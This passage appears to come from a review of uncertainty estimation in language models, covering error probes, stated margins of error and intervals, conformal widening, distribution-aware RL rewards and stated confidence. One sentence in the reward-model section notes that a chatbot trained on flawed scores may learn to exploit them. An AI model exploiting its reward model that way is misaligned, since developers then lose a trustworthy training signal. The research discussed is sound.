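Estimated ambiguity often helped more than the labels it was meant to reproduce, even though the estimates were poor (AUROC 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA). Staliūnaitė and colleagues think that a graded estimate carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that the ambiguity model uses several uncertainty scores and passes some of their information to a head that otherwise gets only one. When the heads already had all six scores, the gain was at most 0.02. Ambiguity does make errors harder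 to predict, but combining several scores helps more than detecting ambiguity does.

In the Pac-Man example, another version of the method lowered the predicted probability of error from 73.8% to 0.0%. The estimated probability of ambiguity was 53%, compared with 44% for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet. That difference is too small to justify a predicted error of 0.0%.

The correction also depends on what counts as an error. In these tests, an answer is right if it fits any reasonable reading of the question. A vague meal description such as "a bowl of pasta" also has several reasonable readings, but only one matches what the person ate. In that case, uncertainty from ambiguity is a real risk of error, and the predictor should not discount it.

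### Looking inside the model

Other error predictors use a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it calculates internally while processing text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. Probes often perform well, but that doesn't show whether the hidden states contain any information that the output doesn't.

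Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested whether a model's hidden states help predict its errors, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and questions about computer security. They first built a strong predictor from the question, the answer, the token probabilities, the agreement among repeated samples and the model's stated confidence, then added the hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for the other. When the models had to recall the official identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004.

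The second task left little room for improvement. For one of the models, the identifiers in the answer alone were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.983. Hidden states may therefore still be useful for open-ended questions, despite the tiny gains. The results do show that a probe's high score on its own can be misleading, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting how much the probe adds to the information in the output.

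Hidden states may be more useful before the model has stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that used the hidden states from the question and the first 48 tokens of a response. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, it predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text and 0.641 for a simple classifier based on the words. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same text predicted better than the simple classifier, and across questions the hidden states did not beat it. This fits Gollakota and colleagues' point that internal values mainly help a simple loss predictor. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

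## Language models that give a number with a margin of error

Training an error predictor requires examples with known answers, and a probe requires access to the model's internal values. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot may have neither, but can still get a margin of error from the chatbot itself.

### Asking, sampling and reading probabilities

The simplest way to get a margin of error is to ask the model for σ along with its estimate. A user can also ask for an interval, such as a 90% interval, which should contain the true value with 90% probability. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval is 3.29σ wide, so a range of 30 to 70 g implies a σ of about 12 g. Intervals can also be lopsided, which suits quantities that may turn out far larger than expected but not far smaller.

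Another way is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. This works with any model, but the user pays for the extra answers. The variation also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the answers are nearly identical however hard the question is. The answers also don't vary when the model makes the same error every time, as with the cheese sandwich.

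Some programs read the whole distribution from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible number. Biggs and Willis (2026), in *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, note that these distributions can be too broad. They found a worse problem when they sampled a series of values from a model one at a time, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. Small errors built up, and by 256 points most of the sampled series had drifted far from the data.

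A probe can estimate the scatter without sampling. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), 90% intervals from such a probe contained about 91% of the numbers the language model generated. The share of true values they would contain could differ, because it depends on how well the model's scatter matches its errors.

### A stated σ for molecules

In October 2026, Busch, Tacke and colleagues tested the direct request in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, using four datasets and seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One dataset gives the lipophilicity of molecules, which is how they divide between water and an oily solvent. Two give how strongly molecules block an enzyme, which is BACE-1 in one dataset and an enzyme of the COVID-19 virus in the other. The fourth, ESOL, gives how well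 molecules dissolve in water.

Each prompt contained 30 to 1,000 example molecules with their measured values, followed by one new molecule. Busch and colleagues asked for a prediction of the new molecule's value and a σ, and explained that the measured value should fall within σ of the prediction about 68% of the time. They tested 150 molecules per dataset, sent each prompt three times and averaged the replies. They also trained eight conventional methods on the same example molecules.

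Many published measurements are on the internet, so a model may have memorized them. Busch and colleagues searched seven public collections of training text for the test molecules, and asked each model for the published values without showing it any examples. Three datasets passed both checks, but ESOL did not, because six of the seven models reproduced more digits of its values than guessing would explain. Sonnet 5.5 gave 37% of the ESOL values correctly to three significant figures.

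On the three clean datasets, the Spearman correlation between σ and |e| was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and never above 0.46. It didn't clearly rise or fall as the number of examples grew, and the conventional methods had similar correlations. With 150 molecules, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.15, so most of the differences between the models could be due to chance.

These correlations are less disappointing than they look, because even perfect σ values might give a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.55, depending on how much σ varies. Busch and colleagues did not calculate this maximum for their models, so it is unclear how much the ranking could improve.

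The stated σ values were also coarse. Even after averaging over three replies, the median test had only 30 distinct values for its 150 molecules. When Busch and colleagues selected the half of the molecules with the smallest σ, the cutoff fell inside a group of tied molecules in 286 of 336 cases. They therefore calculated the expected error of choosing among the tied molecules at random.

The models' σ seems to have depended partly on how similar a molecule was to the examples in the prompt. With 30 examples, σ had a median correlation of −0.56 with the similarity between the test molecule and its closest example, so σ was usually smaller when the prompt contained a similar molecule. But the error itself had a median correlation of only −0.21 with this similarity, so similarity was a sensible but weak basis for confidence in these tests.

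Scatter among the three replies was usually a worse guide to the errors than the stated σ. It ranked them better in only 8 of 126 comparisons on the clean datasets, and combining it with the stated σ made almost no difference on average. Three replies are too few to measure scatter well, so these results are weak evidence about sampling with 30 or 100 replies.

### The most certain half, and the effect of memory

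Someone who uses only a model's safest predictions cares about the error of those predictions, which depends on the model's accuracy as well as how well it ranks its predictions by uncertainty. Busch and colleagues measured the root mean square error (RMSE) of the half of the molecules with the smallest σ. For lipophilicity, the best language models had the lowest error in this half when there were few examples. Much of this advantage came from being more accurate across all the molecules. With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5 had an RMSE of 0.60 over all 150 molecules, while TabPFN, a pre-trained network for tables of data, had 1.17.

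On the other two clean datasets, the best language models did about as well as the best conventional method. For the COVID-19 enzyme, keeping only the more certain half of the predictions reduced TabPFN's error by 33% to 51% when it had at least 60 examples. The median reduction for the language models was 16% to 32%, although their σ correlated with the error about as well as TabPFN's did. This is probably because RMSE depends mostly on the largest errors, while Spearman correlation weights every rank equally.

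On ESOL the correlation between σ and |e| rose to about 0.4 to 0.6. The models had memorised some of the values, and their stated σ was smaller for those than for the values they had to estimate. A test on memorised data can therefore make a model's uncertainty look more useful than it would be on new molecules.

Even so, σ did not shrink enough for the remembered values. The root mean square of e/σ should be 1. For Sonnet 5.5 with the largest number of examples, it was 0.42 on the molecules that at least one model had recalled, so σ was more than twice as large as it should have been. On the molecules that no model had recalled, it was 1.27, so σ was too small. Over all 150 molecules it was 0.87, which is closer to 1 only because the two faults partly cancel.

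Busch and colleagues did not test whether σ was the right size on the clean datasets, so their study doesn't justify treating these σ values as margins of error. A chemist could still reasonably use them to decide which molecules to measure first.

### Intervals that miss too often

Large tests usually ask for intervals, because it is easy to count how many contain the true value. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions that call for a rough estimate. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is given as an exponent of ten, so 10¹³ pennies is recorded as 13. They used 500 questions to work out corrections and another 500 for testing.

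Researchers asked three small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for intervals at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%.

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model's knowledge implies a full distribution of possible answers, but each reply uses only one slice of it, which sits at a random position and contains a share β of the probability. A 90% interval then covers 90% of the slice, or 0.9β of the full distribution. If β is 0.65, requests for 90%, 95% and 99% produce coverage of about 59%, 62% and 64%, and no request can produce more than 65%. GPT-4o-mini's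 figures roughly fit this pattern, given that the margin of error with 500 questions is about four percentage points.

The theory implies a remedy, which is to ask the model for its 90% interval many times. The slices start at different places, so the lower ends of the intervals vary. The 5th percentile of these lower ends is the correct 5th percentile of the full distribution, whatever the value of β. Similarly, the 95th percentile of the upper ends is the correct 95th percentile of the full distribution.

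Flat coverage is only weak evidence for this theory, because a model that gave roughly the same interval at every requested level would produce the same pattern, and asking it repeatedly would not help. GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities provide better evidence. When Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities the model gave to each possible power of ten, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. The model's probabilities therefore contained much of the uncertainty that its stated intervals left out.

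### Widening the intervals

If intervals are too narrow, the obvious correction is to widen them until they contain enough true answers. Conformal prediction is a way of doing this with a guarantee. It starts with n questions whose answers are known and the model's interval for each, from L to U. For each true answer y, calculate

s = max(L − y, y − U)

The value s is the distance by which y falls outside the interval, or a negative number if y is inside. The method sorts the values of s from smallest to largest and takes the one in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage. With n = 500 questions and a target of 90%, this is the 451st value. The method then extends both ends of every new interval by that amount.

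Average coverage on new questions of the same kind will be at least 90%, however poor the original intervals were. In FermiEval, the correction brought all three models' coverage close to the requested levels.

Coverage alone doesn't show whether the widened intervals are useful, since an interval from zero to infinity would contain every positive answer. Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler score, a proper score that adds the width of the interval to 2/α times the distance by which it misses the answer. Lower scores are better. The correction reduced the average score by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level. For GPT-4o-mini, the score at the 99% level fell from 238 to 109, which is still very poor because the units are powers of ten. Either the intervals were extremely wide, or they missed a few answers by an enormous distance.

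Like rescaling σ, this correction leaves the order of the uncertainties unchanged. If the original widths don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, the widened intervals won't either.

Other conformal methods adjust the interval's width to each case, but narrower intervals often mean lower coverage. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) compared several of these methods on the scores that language models give to summaries and chains of reasoning. The methods that reliably reached about 90% coverage gave the widest intervals, and some of those with narrower intervals often fell below 85%.

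### Newer models

FermiEval's commercial models were small and are now old. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 newer ones on 1,000 questions based on news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search a collection of about 320,000 articles before answering.

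No model's 90% intervals contained 90% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. Most models' intervals contained the answer more than 80% of the time for quantities between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time for quantities over 100,000.

Qin and Andriushchenko also tried three models at confidence levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. Unlike the FermiEval models, these widened their intervals at higher levels, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the level. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt didn't state the level. More reasoning raised coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 but made little difference for GPT-5.1.

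All the models tended to give wider intervals where their estimates were worse, which suggests that width contains some information about error. But the measurement may exaggerate this, because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model always predicts 100, with an interval from 90 to 110. If the true value is 100, the relative width is 0.2 and the relative error is 0. If the true value is 10, the relative width is 2 and the relative error is 9, so both are larger even though the interval is the same.

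More recent models still have this problem. In *CausalDS* (2026), models estimate from data how much one thing affects another. GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 46% of the time. That figure is uncertain because the two versions of the test had only 7 and 34 suitable tasks per run, but every model did worst on intervals.

Sometimes the main fault is in the estimate. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) asked ten models to forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres. On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, but all of them exaggerated the size of several. They predicted that an AI voice agent would cause about five times as many repeat calls as it did. An interval around such an estimate has to be very wide to include the true value.

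Siddiqui and Perera also ranked the models by their forecasts for 33 real organisational changes, and the ranking closely matched the one from the simulations. They attribute the match partly to how well each model judges its own uncertainty. If so, this skill carries over to some extent between sets of questions, so testing a model on one set gives some idea of how far to trust its intervals on another.

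### Why a squared-error reward removes the scatter

Reinforcement learning can train a model to give better numbers, and a common reward for each sampled answer is minus its squared error. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, explain why this ruins the scatter as a measure of uncertainty. For meals that look the same to the model, the expected squared error is

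(average answer − average true value)² + variance of the answers + variance of the true values

The model can't change the last term, but it can reduce the middle one to zero by always giving the same answer. Suppose the true carbohydrate content of these meals is normally distributed around 50 g with a standard deviation of 10 g. If the model always answers 50 g, its expected squared error is 100 g². If its answers instead follow the same distribution as the true values, they represent the uncertainty correctly, but the expected squared error doubles to 200 g². Training therefore pushes the model towards a single answer, however uncertain that answer is.

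### Rewarding a set of answers

The alternative that Park and colleagues propose, Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR), scores all the answers to a question together. It treats them as a forecast distribution and calculates the CRPS, which for a set of samples equals

average distance from the answers to the true value − ½ × average distance between answers

The second average covers every ordered pair, including each answer paired with itself. The first term favours answers near the truth, and the second favours answers that differ from each other. In the carbohydrate example, always answering 50 g gives an expected CRPS of 8.0 g. A large set of answers distributed like the true values gives 5.6 g, the lowest possible value.

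Reinforcement learning needs a separate reward for each answer. DAR calculates the CRPS again without that answer, and the reward is the amount by which the CRPS gets worse. Suppose the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8:

| Answer removed | Average distance to 5 | Half the average distance between answers | CRPS | Reward for the removed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.111 | 0.889 | – |
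| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.361 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.361 |

The answer 8 is three times as far from the true value as the answer 4, but it gets the same reward because it is the only answer above the true value. The answer 3 is closer than 8 but gets a smaller reward because 4 already represents the answers below the true value.

Park and colleagues trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same question. In this example, the average is 0.278, so training makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely. The squared-error rewards for 3, 4 and 8 would be −4, −1 and −9. Their average would be −4.67, so training would make 3 and 4 more likely and 8 less likely.

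If the model can learn the exact value, DAR does not encourage scatter, because the best CRPS is zero and the model reaches it only when every answer is correct. With a limited number of samples, the score favours slightly too little scatter, because the second term, which rewards scatter, includes each answer's distance from itself, which is always zero. With the 12 answers per question that Park and colleagues used, this term is on average 11/12 of its proper value.

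### Results for code and molecules

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the running time or memory use of programs and three properties of molecules. At test time they averaged 32 answers to get each prediction. The correlations below are between predicted and true values, not between uncertainty and error:

| Task | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | DAR |
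|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Spearman correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use | Spearman correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility (ESOL) | RMSE | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy | RMSE | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity | RMSE | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

DAR was the most accurate of the three on every task, though its advantage on ESOL was negligible. Some of the gain may come from averaging the answers, because errors on opposite sides of the true value partly cancel. A squared-error reward with an added bonus for varied answers helped less, with an RMSE of 0.807 for lipophilicity. A specialised network that uses the three-dimensional shape of molecules still beat DAR on all three molecular tasks.

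Park and colleagues measured uncertainty as σ, the standard deviation of the sampled answers. They rescaled the variances of all three methods with the same procedure, then checked how often 90% intervals contained the true value. This coverage differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points for DAR, 15 for supervised fine-tuning and 42 for the squared-error reward. Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, the squared-error intervals must have contained only about half of the true values. Rescaling probably could not fix them because many answers were identical, and multiplying a variance of zero still gives zero. In plots of σ against error, DAR's σ also followed the error most closely.

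Before rescaling, however, DAR's scatter was far too small. For lipophilicity, its answers had a standard deviation of about 0.13, while the RMSE was 0.78, six times as large. The running-time results also suggest too little scatter. DAR raised the share of questions with answers on both sides of the true value from 38% to 54%, but the share should be about 85% if the true value were like a thirteenth draw from the same distribution as the 12 answers, because it would then be the lowest or highest of the 13 only 2 times in 13.

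Repeated training on the same examples may be part of the cause. The training runs were long enough to go through all 4,200 lipophilicity molecules 18 times. As Jordahn and colleagues found for networks with a variance output, errors on repeated examples become too small to show how large the errors on new ones will be.

Running time was also the only task on which supervised fine-tuning had a better CRPS than DAR, 0.307 against 0.339. DAR's answers were too close together on a few very difficult programs. Without the worst 2% of cases, DAR was slightly better, but those are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

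DAR needs no second model, unlike CARE-PPO, which uses a critic, and calculating the reward takes only 0.04% of the training time. But the uncertainty appears only in the spread of the model's answers, so anyone who wants a margin of error has to generate many answers to each question.

### Reward models with a spread

In much of the training of chatbots, the reward is itself a predicted number. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people have said which one they prefer. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

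1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A reward model's scores can be badly wrong for unusual answers, and a chatbot trained on them may learn to exploit the mistakes. If the reward model also gives a margin of error for each score, developers can lower the reward for answers with uncertain scores or ask people to judge more answers like them.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to get this spread: disagreement among several small output networks, disagreement among several fine-tuned versions of the model, dropout, and a Bayesian calculation for a single linear output. It counted a choice between two answers as confident if the ranges around their scores did not overlap. Its main measure rose with confident choices that matched people's preferences and fell with confident choices that did not. The Bayesian calculation did best in most settings, but the small output networks did better on one of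 the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both the Bayesian calculation and the small output networks improved greatly when the underlying language model had already learned from preference data.

This spread is harder to check than a margin around a carbohydrate estimate, because nobody can measure an answer's true score. Preference data record only which of two answers people chose. Adding the same constant to all of a network's scores doesn't change its predicted preferences, so two networks can score every answer differently and still predict the same choices. *RewardUQ* limits these meaningless differences with a penalty that keeps the scores near zero. It did not train any chatbots with the resulting spreads, so it remains unknown whether a better result on its measure would prevent chatbots from exploiting the reward model.

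## What a language model's stated confidence reflects

An answer that can only be right or wrong has no margin of error, but a user can still ask a chatbot how likely it is to be correct. Asking takes almost no effort and works with any model, although it is harder to establish what the reply measures.

### Ways of asking

A user can ask a model to state its confidence along with its answer, or in reply to a second message that contains the answer. Either way, the user can ask for a percentage, one of several labels such as "highly likely", or an ordinary sentence with words like "probably". The user can also ask in a second message whether the answer is true. If the token probabilities are available, the probability of the reply "true" can serve as the confidence, a measure called P(True).

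Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is in each of several candidate answers in turn. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this with all four options of multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. A well-calibrated model should give low confidence to the three wrong options as well as high confidence to the right one.

How well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is correct depends partly on when the model is asked for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before a model solved a problem with confidence stated afterwards. On maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 before solving to 0.79 afterwards. The gains on factual recall were modest.

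The wording of the request for confidence also matters. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared three ways of asking for confidence along with the answer and three in which a second pass read the finished reasoning and rated it. No version was best in every subject, but rating the reasoning by its hedging words gave the worst results in all of them. In maths, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.74.

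The main alternatives to stated confidence need either more access or more computing:

| Signal | What it requires | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output | Almost none, or one short request |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Almost none |
| Self-consistency | Text output | Several more full answers |
| Probe | Access to internal values, and examples for training | Very little once trained |

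### Early results and the effect of reasoning

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) summarise the early research in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that a model can be trained to state calibrated confidence in words, and Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can sometimes judge their own answers through P(True). In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chatbots' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that stated confidence was systematically too high and changed a lot with the prompt, and that no way of asking for it was always best.

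Since then, many models have begun to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested how this affects stated confidence, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and 270 questions. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off, or by adding "Wait" if the model stopped too early. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of it, mainly because average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%.

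Reasoning also raised accuracy from 41% to 63%, so the two AUROCs were measured on different sets of mistakes. The results for factual questions are more convincing, because about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

A second model that read only the first model's reasoning could estimate similar confidences. Podolak and Verma conclude that the first model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives it wrote down. This conclusion is too strong, because an AUROC of 0.66 without any reasoning is better than chance, and doubts in the reasoning could come from uncertainty inside the model.

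Welch and colleagues found, using questions about images, that long reasoning can also make token probabilities less useful. The model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning wavered between answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence ranked reasoning models' answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, while token probabilities were clearly better in models without reasoning.

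### Different confidences for the same answer

If a stated confidence measures a stable property of the model, asking for it in another format should give roughly the same ranking. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg) tested this in October 2026 with five Qwen2.5 models and six sets of questions, using 500 questions for each of the 30 pairings of model and set. The first of three formats asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

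Before the experiment, the researchers set a Spearman correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for calling the formats consistent. The actual correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

These correlations are so low partly because the stated confidence hardly varied. About 87% of the replies gave a confidence of 90 or more. But this doesn't explain why the same models, when they could pass, did so on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90%. Under that scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model with 90% confidence should always answer.

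Smaller changes in wording can also affect stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash for their confidence in answers they had already given to 99 trivia questions. They then repeated the request in two equivalent forms, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Under a rule that accepts answers with a confidence of 0.8 or above, the new wording reversed the decision for four to nine of the answers (4% to 9%). One model made only eight mistakes and the other nine, so a change of wording could affect about as many decisions as there were mistakes to find.

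Stated confidence also varies with the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. In African languages, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated. Stated confidence ranked the answers less well than token probabilities in both English and the African languages. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found that stated confidence varied more between languages than token probabilities or repeated sampling did.

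### Agreement among repeated answers

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with self-consistency, using a quantity called resolution. It comes from a way of splitting up the Brier score. If a is the overall accuracy, and answers with the same confidence form a group, then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. In the earlier example of 100 questions, half the answers had 90% confidence, half had 50%, and both groups were calibrated, so the calibration error is 0. Each group's accuracy is 20 percentage points from the overall 70%, so the resolution is 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.04 +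 0.21, or 0.17.

All three signals were available for 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Self-consistency, 10 answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues had first rescaled each signal to match the accuracy in its cell, which moved most of the stated confidences close to the average accuracy. This left them roughly calibrated, but they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Self-consistency had twice the resolution but used about ten times as much compute. Its real advantage may be larger, because the pooled resolution of each signal also includes the difference between easy and hard sets of questions.

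The probe was at a disadvantage because it was trained to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, not whether they would be right. All the models also belonged to one family and had at most 7 billion parameters.

Meyer and colleagues found the opposite with much stronger models. Confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are imprecise because the models made so few mistakes. Agreement with three answers also has only four possible levels, so there are many ties.

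But taking more samples would not remove all of self-consistency's weakness, because a model's answers can agree when it keeps making the same mistake, as with the cheese sandwich. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, including one about the origin of the ambulance, all three extra answers repeated the mistake.

Del and colleagues provide broader evidence in favour of stated confidence. In March 2026 they tested three open reasoning models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. When they sampled several answers, they averaged the confidences stated for the most common one. The combined signal is the average of this figure and the share of answers that agree. The AUROCs were:

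| Signal | Maths | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 2 answers | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, 2 answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, 8 answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

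Stated confidence outperformed self-consistency on average at every sample size, and combining the two signals over two answers worked better than using either alone over eight. The paper's headline gain of 12 points applies only to maths and compares the combined signal from two answers with the stated confidence from one. In the other subjects the gain was about 6 points. About 2 points of each gain came from averaging stated confidence over two answers instead of one.

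Combining self-consistency with stated confidence probably works so well because two sampled answers either agree or disagree, so self-consistency can only sort questions into two groups. Stated confidence then ranks the questions within each group. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as neither was zero.

Self-consistency, however, was better than stated confidence on law questions and on a set of 60 competition maths problems. Meyer and colleagues also averaged the two signals but found no reliable improvement for either of their models. On some tasks, stated confidence adds almost no useful information. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could judge the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers.

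### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may be only loosely related to correctness. In June 2026, Kumaran proposed that it mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer, and tested this in two phases.

In the first phase, a model answered a question. It then received its answer back in a separate request and rated its confidence, either with one of ten labels from "no chance" to "almost certain" or with a number. Nothing in this phase mentioned a later decision. In the second phase, the model received the question and its answer again and chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know".

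Kumaran then calculated how well the same confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. The gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. For token probabilities in models without reasoning, it averaged only 0.015.

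As Kumaran points out, a gap between how well confidence predicts the model's decision to answer and how well it predicts correctness proves little by itself. If a model answers the same 100 questions with perfectly calibrated confidences of 90% and 50%, and withholds every answer at 50%, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is 0.74. That gap of 0.26 is as large as any that Kumaran found for labelled confidence in models without reasoning, even though the confidence here matches the probability of being right.

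Kumaran therefore used token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence about correctness, and removed the part of stated confidence that these probabilities could predict. In models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran argues that the remainder should predict neither if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness.

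This argument works only if the noise affects the stated number and not the decision. Suppose two answers each have a 70% chance of being right, but the model estimates 90% for the first and 50% for the second, perhaps because the first contains a familiar name. It commits to the first and withholds the second. After controlling for the true chance, the model's confidence perfectly predicts its decision but doesn't predict correctness, even though both numbers were inaccurate estimates of correctness. Kumaran's results fit this explanation as well as they fit a separate signal for commitment.

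The evidence from inside the models has the same problem. In Gemma 4, a probe that read the internal values just after the answer predicted the later decision to give or withhold it with an AUROC of 0.94, while another probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The decision should be easier to predict in any case, because the model produces it, whereas correctness depends on facts that the model may not have learned. Kumaran also changed how often Gemma 4 withheld answers by adjusting its internal values along a direction associated with stated confidence. This shows that the decision depends on something related to confidence, but a mistaken estimate of correctness could have the same effect.

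A better test would vary the penalty for a wrong answer. A higher penalty should make a model less ready to commit to an answer, but it does not make the answer less likely to be right. As the penalty rises, stated confidence should therefore fall if it measures readiness to commit, and stay the same if it estimates correctness. Kumaran's experiment could not distinguish these possibilities because the models stated their confidence before they learned about the decision.

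### When wrong answers cost more

An experiment from January 2026 comes close to this test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost a penalty λ, which the prompt stated. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), so a model should answer only if

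c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The required confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for mistakes rose from 0.1 to 100. This would count against Kumaran's interpretation if the models had become less ready to commit to an answer, but they may not have, since their decisions hardly changed either and they kept answering almost everything. A decisive test needs a model that abstains more when the penalty is higher.

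The two studies also seem to disagree about whether decisions follow stated confidence at all. Their findings are compatible if a model's confidence affects which answers it withholds but the model does not raise its threshold when the penalty rises. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

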